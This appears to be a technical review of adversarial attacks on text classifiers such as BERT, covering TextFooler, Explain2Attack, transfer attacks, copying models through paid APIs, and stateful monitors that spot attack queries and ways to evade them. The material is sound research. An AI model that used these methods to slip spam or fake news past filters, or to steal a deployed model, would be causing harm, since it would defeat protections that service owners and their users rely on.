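# Transfer attacks on text models that do not query the victim, and their limitations

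## Adversarial texts, queries and surrogate models

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, spam and ordinary mail, or real and fake news. An adversarial text is one that someone has altered slightly, trying to keep its meaning, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Researchers make such texts to see how fragile classifiers are, and sometimes to retrain them on the texts that fooled them. A spammer could use the same methods to get past a filter.

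Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model. The attacker cannot see its parameters and can at best send it texts and read its output. Each such exchange is a query. Most attacks on text classifiers use many queries because they repeatedly change a word, submit the text, and use the output to decide on the next change.

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters a text until it misleads a surrogate, a model under their own control, and then submits that text to the victim, hoping that both models share the weakness. This saves queries, but the attacker must obtain a surrogate and the data to train it. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *BufferSearch*, a paper on attacking with fewer queries, that transfer attacks have the same drawbacks as learned salience, a technique that uses other data to predict which words matter to the victim.

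### The formal definition

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave a definition that other papers on text repeat almost unchanged. Let F be the victim and F(X) the label it assigns to a text X. An altered text X′ is adversarial if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Sim scores how close two texts are in meaning and grammar, from 0 to 1, and ε is a threshold that the attacker sets. Without the second condition the problem is trivial, because an attacker could change the label of a negative review by replacing it with a positive one.

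Lv and colleagues give the example of a film review that reads "this one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit". The victim was BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, trained further to classify film reviews. It labelled the review negative, but replacing "toilet" with "loo" changed the label to positive, even though a human reader takes both sentences for the same insult.

Other cases are less clear, because Sim is a program used in place of a human reader. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, the two labels agreed 92% of the time. In a similar test by Lv and colleagues, five judges correctly labelled 72.3% of the originals and 65.2% of the altered texts. So some alterations confuse people too, and in those cases it is doubtful that the classifier made a mistake.

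Some papers compare the new label with the true label instead of with F(X). The two versions are equivalent for texts that the victim originally classified correctly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, found that the literature assumes this setting.

### The two stages of a word-substitution attack

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, has become the usual baseline for attacks that replace words with synonyms. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and see the predicted label and confidence scores.

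In stage one the attack finds out which words matter. Write P(Y, X) for the victim's confidence that text X has label Y, and X∖w for the text with the word w deleted. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits what is left, and records the fall in confidence:

I(w) = P(Y, X) − P(Y, X∖w)

Sometimes the deletion alone is enough to switch the label from Y to another label Z. TextFooler then adds the rise in confidence for Z:

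I(w) = [P(Y, X) − P(Y, X∖w)] + [P(Z, X∖w) − P(Z, X)]

With only two labels, the bracketed terms are equal, so the word's salience score, I(w), doubles and the word moves up the ranking. TextFooler sorts the words by I(w) and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

In stage two, TextFooler works down that ranking from the top. For each word, it finds up to 50 synonyms using word vectors (lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings lie close together). It discards synonyms that are a different part of speech and those that would lower the sentence's similarity to the original below the threshold ε. It then submits one version of the text to the victim for each remaining synonym. If any version changes the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers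 the victim's confidence most and moves to the next word.

The ranking accounts for most of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random, keeping stage two and the share of words changed the same, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, against 11.5% under the full attack. This is why later methods work hard to estimate word salience with fewer queries.

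For a sentence of 20 words, the attack needs one query for the original and 20 for the deletions. If every word had 50 usable synonyms and the attack succeeded only on the last one tried, stage two would add 20 × 50 = 1,000 queries, for a total of 1,021. The attack usually needs far fewer because it skips stop words, the filters remove many synonyms, and the search ends at the first success.

Lv and colleagues measured TextFooler as a baseline for their own method, which saves queries in stage two by recording which substitutions worked on earlier texts. On MR, a collection of film reviews about 20 words long, TextFooler needed an average of 97.7 queries per text against a WordCNN, a fairly small neural network that processes a text as a series of word vectors, and cut its accuracy from 78.0% to 1.2%. On IMDB, where the reviews average 215 words, it needed 693.8 queries against BERT and cut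 accuracy from 90.9% to 11.2%. Stage one takes about 215 queries on an IMDB review of average length, a little under a third of the total, compared with about a fifth on MR.

These averages are not safe to compare across papers. For the same two pairings of dataset and architecture, Jin and colleagues had reported 123 and 1,134 queries, while Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, got 112.8 and 980.5. The victims in Lv and colleagues' paper start from the same accuracies as those in Jin and colleagues', so they were probably the same models, in which case the difference in queries comes from the settings. One setting that differs is the minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its synonym, which was 0.7 for Jin and colleagues and 0.5 for Lv and colleagues. If a change in settings can move the count by more than a third, a paper that claims a 10% saving for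 a new method needs to run the baseline under the same settings.

### Why attackers want fewer queries

A hundred queries per sentence is trivial on a model the attacker runs locally, but may be a lot against a deployed service. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya et al., 2017) lists the obstacles: rate limits, the price of each request, and the attacker's wish not to raise suspicion. It formulates the problem as finding the attack that uses the fewest queries while keeping changes to the input within a set limit. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas et al., 2018) also treats a cap on queries as one of three realistic restrictions. Another is that the victim returns only a label, which would badly weaken TextFooler because both its stages rely on changes in the confidence score.

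Both the number and the pattern of queries can expose an attacker. TextFooler sends the victim dozens of near-copies of one sentence, which ordinary customers don't do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a defence that monitors the sequence of queries and raises an alarm when new ones closely resemble earlier ones. The paper also developed a way for attackers to evade such monitors. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) considers attackers who hide their queries among harmless ones or spread them over several accounts.

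How much this matters for text is harder to judge. Lv and colleagues and Hossam and colleagues both cite the risk of discovery as a reason to save queries, but neither group tested its attack against a monitor. The argument is plausible, and it favours transfer attacks most, because an attacker who submits a single finished text leaves no sequence of queries to examine. On MR against the WordCNN, BufferSearch cuts the number of queries from about 98 to about 52, but neither paper shows that a realistic monitor would catch the longer attack and miss the shorter one.

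### Where transfer attacks come from

Researchers first noticed with images that an input altered to mislead one neural network often misled another, even one with a different design or different training data. An attacker could therefore train a surrogate and attack that instead, but training it took a lot of labelled data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) removed this requirement by using the victim's outputs as labels. They sent the victim a handful of inputs, trained a surrogate on the answers, used the surrogate to generate new inputs in the directions where its output changed most, and sent those to the victim for labelling too. An image classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images they then crafted on the surrogate. In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow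 (2016) used 800 labelling queries per victim and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues dropped the labelling queries as well. They crafted images on ready-made networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and submitted them to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and set of labels they did not know. The service misclassified many of the images. They also introduced the surrogate ensemble, in which the attacker looks for one change that misleads several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that a weakness shared by four or five models is more likely to exist in another.

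Transfer attacks are harder on text than on images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount, using the surrogate's gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, to choose the direction. A word can only be swapped for another, and it has a few dozen acceptable swaps at most, so the attacker has much less room to find a change that fools both the surrogate and the victim.

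Models also differ in their tokenizers, the components that split text into the units a model processes. One model may treat "loo" as a single word, another may not have it in its vocabulary, and a character-level model processes it as three letters. The same substitution therefore changes each model's input differently. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 text classifiers and found that the choice of tokenizer affected transfer more than architecture, word vectors or model size did.

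Early text attacks accordingly transferred poorly. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had misled one model and gave them to two others, which still classified between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. For the images of Liu and colleagues, the corresponding range was 5% to 39%. The comparison somewhat favours images, because Liu and colleagues deliberately increased the distortion after finding that barely altered images transferred badly, whereas TextFooler stops at the first word change that alters its own victim's label. A text attack designed for transfer would have to keep changing the text past that point, which would make it less similar to the original.

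### Four kinds of access that "no queries" can hide

The claim that an attack does not query the victim may mean several things. Suya and colleagues distinguish attacks mainly by whether the attacker makes interactive queries before submitting the final input, and they grade separately how far the attacker's data overlap with the victim's training data. For text attacks, it helps to make slightly finer distinctions by asking about each of the following.

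1. Queries to label training data. The attacker sends texts to the victim and trains the surrogate on the answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with images. In the extreme case, model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the victim outright. Crafting may then need no queries whatever, but by that time the victim has answered hundreds or thousands. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a paper on images, excludes queries to the target "during attack generation". Read literally, that rule would still leave an attacker free to query beforehand.

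2. Queries while crafting. This is what TextFooler does: the victim's output on one version of the text determines the next version. Some attacks mix the approaches, for instance by finding a good starting point on a surrogate and finishing the job on the victim. Suya and colleagues call these hybrid attacks and keep them apart from pure transfer.

3. Knowledge of the victim's training data. An attacker can avoid every query and still have a large advantage if the surrogate learned from the same texts as the victim. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) shows how easily the two go together. Its attacker never queries the target and has no access to its architecture or parameters, but trains the main surrogate on the same partition of the data. Yuan and colleagues, too, trained all their classifiers on the standard training set of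 each benchmark. Experimenters do this because it is convenient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes training on the victim's dataset, or on another from the same distribution, as an ordinary option for an attacker without access to the model. Suya and colleagues found complete overlap to be the most explored setting for attacks without queries, though they think real attackers are more likely to have plenty of loosely similar data, and they cite evidence that success can drop a good deal once the overlap goes. A pretrained model downloaded from the internet counts here as well if its makers trained it on data like the victim's.

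4. Several submissions of finished texts. Even the purest transfer attack has to submit something. If the attacker prepares five versions of a text and counts a success when any of them works, that is five tries, and an attacker who can see which one worked has received five answers from the victim. Liu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, for example, score their candidate texts on surrogates and keep the top ones, in the plural, as final. The effect on a reported success rate can be large. Suppose one text misleads the victim 30% of the time. Five independent tries would succeed at least once in 83% of cases. Versions of the same text are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but a rate based on the best of five still cannot stand beside a rate based on one.

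## Explain2Attack: learning which words matter from other data

TextFooler ranks the words of a text by deleting each one in turn and querying the victim with the rest. Explain2Attack, which Hossam and colleagues published in 2020, ranks them with a neural network that the attacker has already trained on a different dataset. People praise and criticise restaurants and films in much the same words, so a network that has learned which words indicate a restaurant reviewer's opinion should also find the words that do so in a film review. The attacker needs a labelled dataset from a similar domain but not the victim's training data, and can rank the words without querying the victim.

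The rest of the attack follows TextFooler and still queries the victim to choose each synonym. Explain2Attack is therefore a query-based attack with one stage replaced, not a transfer attack.

### How the selector learns

The attacker trains two networks together, a selector and a surrogate classifier. The selector scores every word in a text and passes on only k words, favouring those with high scores. The classifier predicts the text's label from those k words. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictions, so the selector learns to pick words that reveal the label. After training, the attacker keeps only the selector.

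This design comes from L2X, a method for explaining a model's predictions that Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018). Its objective is to choose the set S of k words that has the highest mutual information with the label Y. If Xₛ stands for the chosen words, the mutual information is

MI(Xₛ; Y) = E[ log ( P(Xₛ, Y) / (P(Xₛ) P(Y)) ) ]

where E is the average over texts and labels. The quantity measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the words are known. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are negative, and "dreadful" occurs only in those. Seeing "dreadful" settles the label, while seeing "film", which is equally common in both halves, leaves the odds where they were.

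Nobody can compute this directly for real texts, because it requires the true probability of each label given any k words. Chen and colleagues first rewrite it as

MI(Xₛ; Y) = E[ log P(Y | Xₛ) ] + constant

and then replace the unknown P with Q, the probability that the surrogate classifier gives. The average of log Q can never exceed the average of log P, so raising it pushes up a lower bound on the mutual information. In practice this is the ordinary training objective for a classifier, except that the classifier gets k words instead of the whole text.

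The bound is exact only if Q equals P, so a badly trained classifier can make the selector choose the wrong words. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many explanation methods in one framework, adds that L2X also requires the model being explained to give the true label probabilities. Explain2Attack avoids this second condition by training on the dataset's own labels, but its selector then learns nothing about any particular model. For example, a selector trained on restaurant reviews cannot learn that a victim associates some director's name with bad films.

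### What the Gumbel-Softmax layer does

Neural networks learn by making small adjustments in whatever direction improves the result. This doesn't work for choosing k words from a text, because each word is either in or out, and a tiny change in its score usually doesn't change which words are chosen. Trying every choice is also impractical, since a review of 215 words has about 5 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten.

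The Gumbel-Softmax layer gets round the problem by making a random choice that is almost, but not quite, all-or-nothing. Let pᵢ be the probability that the selector gives to word i. The layer adds a random number Gᵢ to log pᵢ and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each word gets the highest noisy score with probability pᵢ. A lower temperature τ gives more of the weight to the word with the highest noisy score. If two words have noisy scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the first gets 62% of the weight at τ = 1, but more than 99% at τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used. The weights still change smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust them.

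Each such draw picks roughly one word. The layer makes k independent draws and gives each word the largest weight it received in any of them. Two draws may pick the same word, so the layer can select fewer than k words. It then multiplies each word's vector by its weight, which shrinks the vectors of unselected words to almost zero before the classifier receives the text.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to pick ten words from each IMDB review. A sentiment classifier trained on IMDB gave those ten words alone the same label as the full review over 90% of the time, and people who saw only those words agreed with the classifier's label in 84.4% of cases. But L2X had learned from that classifier's own outputs on the same kind of review, which is easier than predicting which words matter to an unknown victim on another dataset.

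### From scores to an attack

To attack a text, Hossam and colleagues run the selector on it once and use the raw scores, before any random draws. They sort the words by score and work down the list as in TextFooler's second stage. That stage still needs the victim's confidence scores, so a victim that returns only labels would block this version of the attack, even though ranking the words requires no queries.

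The selector's training also doesn't match how the attack uses it. Training rewards the selector for choosing the right k words, and the order of the remaining words is a by-product. When a text is hard to attack, the attack can go well below the top k, where training did the least to make the ranking accurate.

### What the experiments found

In every test, the victim classifies reviews as positive or negative. Besides BERT and WordCNN, the victims include a WordLSTM, a network that processes words in order and carries a memory from one to the next. Hossam and colleagues attacked reviews from IMDB and MR, and film reviews from Amazon, which average 100 words. They trained the selectors on IMDB, on the Amazon reviews, or on Yelp, which has 560,000 training reviews of businesses. In each pair of figures below, TextFooler comes first and Explain2Attack second.

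| Victim | Texts attacked | Selector trained on | After-attack accuracy (%) | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | Yelp | 11.88 → 11.32 | 980.5 → 873.5 | 18.7 → 22 |
| BERT | MR | Amazon | 13.59 → 13.34 | 181.6 → 184.07 | 4.2 → 4.8 |
| WordCNN | IMDB | Yelp | 0.60 → 0.61 | 444 → 404.5 | 5.8 → 9.1 |
| WordCNN | Amazon | IMDB | 3.92 → 3.97 | 378.7 → 349.4 | 5.0 → 6.5 |
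| WordCNN | MR | IMDB | 1.50 → 1.31 | 112.8 → 108.7 | 2.3 → 2.8 |
| WordLSTM | IMDB | Amazon | 0.04 → 0.06 | 500.2 → 440.5 | 7.6 → 11.3 |
| WordLSTM | Amazon | IMDB | 2.15 → 2.38 | 392.7 → 369.3 | 7.0 → 8.7 |
| WordLSTM | MR | Amazon | 2.06 → 2.27 | 117.5 → 114.2 | 2.5 → 2.9 |

Accuracy after the attack is practically the same for both methods, and Explain2Attack needs fewer queries in seven of the eight cases. The reduction ranges from about 3%, for the WordLSTM on MR, to about 12%, for the WordLSTM on IMDB. In the eighth case, BERT on MR, Explain2Attack needs a little over 1% more queries.

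Explain2Attack also changes more words in every case, from 14% more for BERT on MR to 57% more for the WordCNN on IMDB. Each extra change risks damaging the text. One of the paper's examples turns "high fidelity", the title of a film, into "high faithful", and another contains "this cinematography concepts". Hossam and colleagues present such sentences as keeping their meaning, which seems overstated.

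The paper also introduces a measure, queries per changed word, on which Explain2Attack beats TextFooler in every comparison. I would not give it much weight, since an attack can improve its score by changing more words. On MR with BERT, Explain2Attack scores 38.6 and TextFooler 43.5 (lower is better), even though Explain2Attack uses more queries and changes more words.

### Why longer texts save more

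TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words, so on a 215-word review, a ranking that needs no queries should reduce the total by about 215. Explain2Attack used only 107 fewer queries than TextFooler against BERT. The other 108 or so must have gone into additional synonym trials in stage two, because the learned ranking put some less useful words near the top. Explain2Attack changed 3.3 more words per review than TextFooler, or about 33 additional queries for each extra word, which is plausible when every word can have up to 50 synonyms.

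The same calculation for the other two victims is less favorable to Explain2Attack. Against the WordCNN, Explain2Attack needed 404.5 queries per IMDB review, about three quarters more than the roughly 229 TextFooler needed, excluding the queries for its word deletions. Against the WordLSTM, the increase is a little over half. These figures are rough because the averages cover only successful attacks, and the reviews in those attacks may not be of average length, but they suggest that the learned ranking is clearly worse than the measured one.

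Explain2Attack still reduces the total number of queries on long texts, because the number of deletion queries it avoids grows in proportion to the length, while the number of extra words it changes grows more slowly. An IMDB review is nearly eleven times as long as an MR review, but for BERT the number of extra words changed rises only between five and six times, from 0.6 to 3.3. On MR, the attack avoids about 20 deletion queries but makes about 22 more synonym queries, so it uses slightly more queries overall.

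Even a ranking as good as TextFooler's that required no queries would have saved only about 22% of the queries on IMDB with BERT, because stage two uses the rest. Lv and colleagues, whose BufferSearch reduces the queries used in stage two, cut TextFooler's queries by 32.6% on average over nine combinations of dataset and victim. They left Explain2Attack out of their experiments because they considered the two methods complementary. That is fair, and the methods could be combined, but it means they never tested their own objections to Explain2Attack.

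### The choice of surrogate data

Those objections are that learned salience may be sensitive to the choice of dataset and the quality of training, and that the training takes a lot of effort. The Explain2Attack paper gives some support to the first. For each victim and dataset, Hossam and colleagues report only the surrogate dataset that gave the best result, so a reader cannot tell how many more queries the attack would need with a poor choice.

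A real attacker would have to make that choice without knowing which selector works best, or attack the victim with several selectors and compare, which takes queries that the reported averages leave out. Picking the most similar dataset would not have worked either. On IMDB film reviews, the selector trained on Yelp business reviews worked best against BERT and the WordCNN, even though a dataset of Amazon film reviews was available. The Amazon selector did better against the WordLSTM. Yelp's advantage may come from its size, since it has more than twenty times as many training reviews, but the paper doesn't test the effect of size separately from that of subject.

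Hossam and colleagues mention that changing the surrogate's architecture also affected attack rates, but they don't say by how much, and all the reported experiments use the standard L2X architecture. They leave to future work how to choose a surrogate and when a selector trained on one domain will work in another. The second question is a large gap, because the whole method assumes that the selector will transfer.

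I'd also have liked to see a simpler baseline. The experiments compare Explain2Attack only with TextFooler, so a simple list of words that are more common in either positive or negative reviews might rank words about as well as the selector. Such a list is most likely to work for sentiment. For a task like news classification, the attacker would need a surrogate dataset with comparable topics, and the paper doesn't test that case.

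### The 2021 follow-up: learning from the victim's answers

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, gave up some of the method's independence from the victim to get a better ranking. They replaced the surrogate dataset's labels with the victim's own output probabilities. The surrogate classifier now has to reproduce the victim's output on the full text from the few words that the selector picks, and training minimises the squared difference between the two:

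E[ ‖ G(Xₛ) − F(X) ‖² ]

Here G is the surrogate classifier and F is the victim. The selector should therefore learn which words matter to this victim, as in the original L2X, but the attacker has to query the victim once for every training text.

With texts from the surrogate dataset, queries per attacked text fell in three of the four cases tested. They fell from 402.5 to 345.6 for the WordCNN on IMDB, from 351.7 to 337.8 for the WordCNN on Amazon, and from 368.7 to 336.0 for the WordLSTM on Amazon. For the WordLSTM on IMDB, they rose from 440.2 to 652.7, well above the 500.2 that TextFooler needed in the 2020 paper. The follow-up does not explain this increase. Learning from the victim therefore does not guarantee a better ranking of words.

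The paper also claims better attack rates in three cases, but after-attack accuracy fell by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.14 percentage points. The two papers' figures for the unmodified Explain2Attack already differ by 0.01 to 0.15 points, so I would disregard these improvements. The query savings are far too large to be explained by that kind of variation.

In another version of the experiment, the attacker has part of the victim's test set and queries the victim with 5,000 of its texts. Hossam and colleagues have in mind someone who happens to hold the victim's data, or a customer who chose the data for a model but cannot see its parameters. This much stronger access helped little. Queries fell from 402.5 to 382.6 for the WordCNN on IMDB and from 368.7 to 357.2 for the WordLSTM on Amazon, and rose slightly in the other two cases. More data did not reliably help either, as most of the best results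 in tests with 5,000 to 20,000 texts came with 15,000 or fewer.

The training formula for this version compares the surrogate classifier's output on a text from the surrogate dataset with the victim's output on a different text, taken from the test set. Hossam and colleagues do not explain how they paired the texts. If the pairs were random, the selector could learn nothing from them about which words matter. That might be why the gains are so small, but the formula could also contain a notation error.

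The averages exclude the queries used for training. The follow-up acknowledges this overhead and argues that the savings outweigh it as the number of attacks grows. With 5,000 training queries and a saving of 19.9 queries per review, an attacker targeting the WordCNN on IMDB would make up for the training after about 250 reviews. Using all 25,000 IMDB training reviews as surrogate texts to attack the WordLSTM on Amazon, where the saving is 32.7, would take about 765 reviews. Using all of Yelp to attack the WordCNN on IMDB would take almost 10,000. A spammer might send that many messages, but someone trying to get one fake news article past a filter would do better with the original method or TextFooler.

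### Learned salience since then

These results are five or six years old, and the victims are small models by 2026 standards. Explain2Attack is still used as a baseline. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, ran it against a BERT model on IMDB and measured 39.26 queries per successful attack, compared with 106.73 for TextFooler. Both had success rates of about 99%. That would be 63% fewer queries, a far larger reduction than the 11% in the original paper.

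I doubt that the two figures measure the same thing. TextFooler needs about 215 queries just to rank the words of an average IMDB review, so a total of 106.73 means that Enhos and colleagues either attacked much shorter texts or counted queries differently. In their test, TextFooler also changed 14.06% of the words, compared with the 3.8% that Lv and colleagues found with the same dataset and type of victim. Enhos and colleagues trained their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to mislead. The result is decent evidence that a learned ranking can still save queries, but not a reliable measure of how many.

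Their own attack learns which substitutions work, rather than which words matter. Before the attack, they collect replacements that have changed a model's label on other reviews and score each one, among other things by how far it lowers the model's confidence and how often it succeeds. The attack then tries the highest-scoring replacements first. This reduced the average to 27.49 queries when the scores came from the victim and to 30.01 when they came from a similar model, in both cases after 2,000 practice attacks that updated the scores. As with the 2021 follow-up, these averages leave out the preparation, which their description suggests took roughly 100,000 adversarial samples for each of 200 common words. They also found that the best replacement for a given word differs between BERT, a WordCNN and a recurrent network, so an attacker who learns from the wrong model loses some of the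 benefit.

Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Strongly concealed adversarial attack against text classification models with limited queries*, also rank words without queries, but they compute each word's importance from its context. They select all the words to change at once, then use a trained generator to write the altered text. They report fewer queries on long texts, where Explain2Attack also did best. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) instead queries the victim to rank words, but aims to use fewer queries than deleting every word in turn. This approach needs no surrogate dataset, so the attacker does not have to choose one.

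Learned rankings may be more promising against victims that return only a label, where TextFooler's deletion scores are unavailable. *OASIS* (2026), a paper on such attacks, cites VIWHard, a 2025 method that relies on an "important-word discriminator".

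## He et al. (2021): copying a classifier through its API, then attacking the copy

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues have the victim label thousands of texts, train a copy of it on the answers, and then use the copy to craft adversarial texts without querying the victim again. Their standard budget for training the copy runs from 7,098 queries for the smallest dataset to 520,000 for the largest. The paper is the first of two that Lv and colleagues cite when they describe transfer attackers as working without access to the victim, but that description fits only the crafting step.

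The victims are BERT classifiers behind an API, through which customers send texts to a model on a company's servers and get its predictions back. The attacker sees the probability the victim assigns to each category, but not the victim's parameters or training data. In most of the experiments, though, the attacker and the victim's owner start from the same pretrained BERT, which anyone can download.

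### Making the copy

The attacker collects texts, sends each to the victim, and stores the probabilities it returns. The attacker then trains a second BERT model to give the same probabilities for the same texts. Training needs no hand labeling and takes four passes over the data on a single graphics processor.

Probabilities are more useful to the attacker than labels alone. If the victim gives one review a 99% probability of being positive and another 55%, both get the label "positive", but the attacker can see from the probabilities that the second is close to the boundary between the categories. An adversarial text has to cross that boundary, so the copy's resemblance to the victim matters most there.

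Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, had already copied BERT models for question answering and other tasks by sending them random sequences of words. The copies cost a few hundred dollars and performed only slightly worse than the victims. Krishna et al. attribute this to the use of pretrained models, since a copy that starts from BERT has already learned English well and needs the victim's answers only to learn the task.

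The procedure resembles distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one that is more expensive to run. CleverHans' *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (2020), a blog post about the same work, points out that a thief doesn't need a smaller model and cares mainly about accuracy. The thief also can't see the victim's internal states, which developers sometimes use to improve distillation.

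He and colleagues were not the first to attack a language system through a copy. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) credit Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) with showing, in machine translation, that adversarial texts crafted on a copy can mislead the original. Chen, He and colleagues instead used a copy to infer private facts, such as age and gender, about the people whose writing the victim was trained on.

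### How close the copies come

He and colleagues copied four victim classifiers. Two rate the sentiment of reviews, one for the American part of Trustpilot (TP-US) and one for Yelp. The other two sort texts by topic, with four topics for AG News and ten for Blog, a collection of blog posts. The attacker queried them with either Amazon reviews or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A query budget of 1x means as many queries as the victim had training texts.

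The table gives the size and price of the 1x budget, then accuracy in per cent on texts that neither model was trained on.

| | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries at 1x | 22,142 | 520,000 | 112,000 | 7,098 |
| Cost at Google's prices | $22.1 | $520 | $112 | $7.1 |
| Victim | 85.53 | 95.57 | 94.47 | 97.07 |
| Copy, from the victim's own training texts | 86.48 | 95.72 | 94.54 | 96.77 |
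| Copy, from reviews, 0.1x | 79.95 | 92.39 | 86.57 | 36.83 |
| Copy, from reviews, 0.5x | 84.21 | 93.25 | 87.31 | 84.59 |
| Copy, from reviews, 1x | 85.33 | 94.06 | 88.63 | 88.16 |
| Copy, from reviews, 5x | 85.82 | 94.95 | 91.27 | 92.75 |
| Copy, from news, 0.1x | 79.20 | 88.24 | 89.13 | 18.04 |
| Copy, from news, 0.5x | 84.18 | 89.76 | 89.84 | 32.92 |
| Copy, from news, 1x | 84.15 | 91.06 | 90.48 | 83.13 |
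| Copy, from news, 5x | 85.46 | 93.13 | 92.26 | 87.64 |

IBM charged three times as much as Google, so a 1x copy would have cost at most $1,560. For TP-US and Yelp, a tenth of the budget is enough to make a usable copy.

Blog is the exception. With a tenth of the query budget, the copy classifies 36.83% of the posts correctly if the attacker queried with reviews, and 18.04% with news. Random guessing among ten equally common topics would get 10%. He et al. attribute the drop to the small size of the dataset. A tenth of the budget is only about 710 queries for Blog but 52,000 for Yelp, which is more than seven times Blog's full budget.

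Size can't be the whole explanation, though. About 2,200 news articles produced a copy within seven points of the TP-US victim's accuracy, while about 3,500 produced a Blog copy with only 32.92% accuracy. Ten topics are harder to learn than a sentiment rating, and if few news articles resemble the blog posts on some topic, the victim's answers will contain little information about that topic.

The choice of query texts also matters elsewhere, though less. News works better than reviews for AG News, and reviews work better for the other three. Chen, He and colleagues report nearly the same accuracies, averaged over five runs, and also measured how much of each test set's vocabulary occurs in the query texts. The better source has the larger overlap in all four cases. For Yelp, the overlap is 52.68% with reviews and 38.69% with news. But overlap is a poor guide to how well a copy does in absolute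 terms, since news overlaps less with Yelp than with Blog and still gives a much better copy of the Yelp victim.

Chen, He and colleagues also tested whether an attacker does better with the victim's own training texts than with others of the same kind. They split each dataset in half, trained the victim on one half and queried it with the other. The resulting copies came within 0.2 points of those made from the victim's own texts on three datasets and within 1.2 points on Blog. Having texts of the same kind helps the attacker, but it hardly matters whether the victim was trained on them.

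### Attacking the copy

Because the attacker owns the copy, they can compute gradients on it. He and colleagues follow a method called Adv-BERT. For a text X with true label Y, it scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by the size of

∂G_Y(X) / ∂eᵢ

where G_Y(X) is the copy's output for the true label and eᵢ is the vector that represents token i. A large value means that a small change to that token would change the output a lot. One such computation scores every token at once, so the attack needs no word-by-word deletions.

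The attack then inserts a typo into the tokens with the highest scores. It can add a letter, drop one, swap two, replace one with a neighbouring key, misspell a word by its sound, or use a common misspelling based on statistics from Wikipedia. None of this involves the victim, which receives only the finished text.

Typos have an advantage over synonyms because a reader can usually tell which word the writer meant. But they are also easier to undo, since a spelling corrector in front of the classifier might remove many of them. He et al. don't test this defense.

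For comparison, they ran TextFooler, DeepWordBug and TextBugger on the same copies. DeepWordBug also misspells words, and TextBugger mixes misspellings with synonyms. All three attacks choose their changes using only the copy's outputs. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that the victim misclassified, first for copies made with the 1x budget and then for 5x. The victim would have misclassified some of these texts without any alteration.

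| Attack run on the copy | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BERT | 48.6 → 47.3 | 35.5 → 43.3 | 47.5 → 53.6 | 64.9 → 76.5 |
| TextFooler | 27.5 → 27.1 | 17.3 → 21.9 | 18.5 → 24.9 | 34.7 → 64.4 |
| TextBugger | 21.3 → 21.1 | 16.3 → 21.3 | 16.1 → 24.7 | 41.2 → 62.7 |
| DeepWordBug | 18.4 → 18.2 | 18.5 → 25.7 | 25.6 → 35.3 | 52.9 → 67.8 |

Adv-BERT is the best attack in every setting, and at 1x it beats the next best by 12 to 22 points. A larger budget helps all four attacks on Yelp, AG News and Blog, with the largest gains on Blog, where the copy had the most room to improve. It makes almost no difference on TP-US, probably because the 1x copy was already as accurate as the victim.

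### When the victim is a different model

An attacker may not know which pretrained model the victim was built from. He et al. tested this case on AG News by always using BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, for the copy and changing the victim. The victims included RoBERTa and XLNet, which are later models similar to BERT.

| Victim | Accuracy of the BERT-base copy (%) | Altered texts the victim misclassified (%) |
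|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.48 | 47.5 |
| BERT-large | 89.88 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.45 | 36.4 |
| XLNet-base | 89.27 | 34.4 |
| XLNet-large | 89.66 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.74 | 27.7 |

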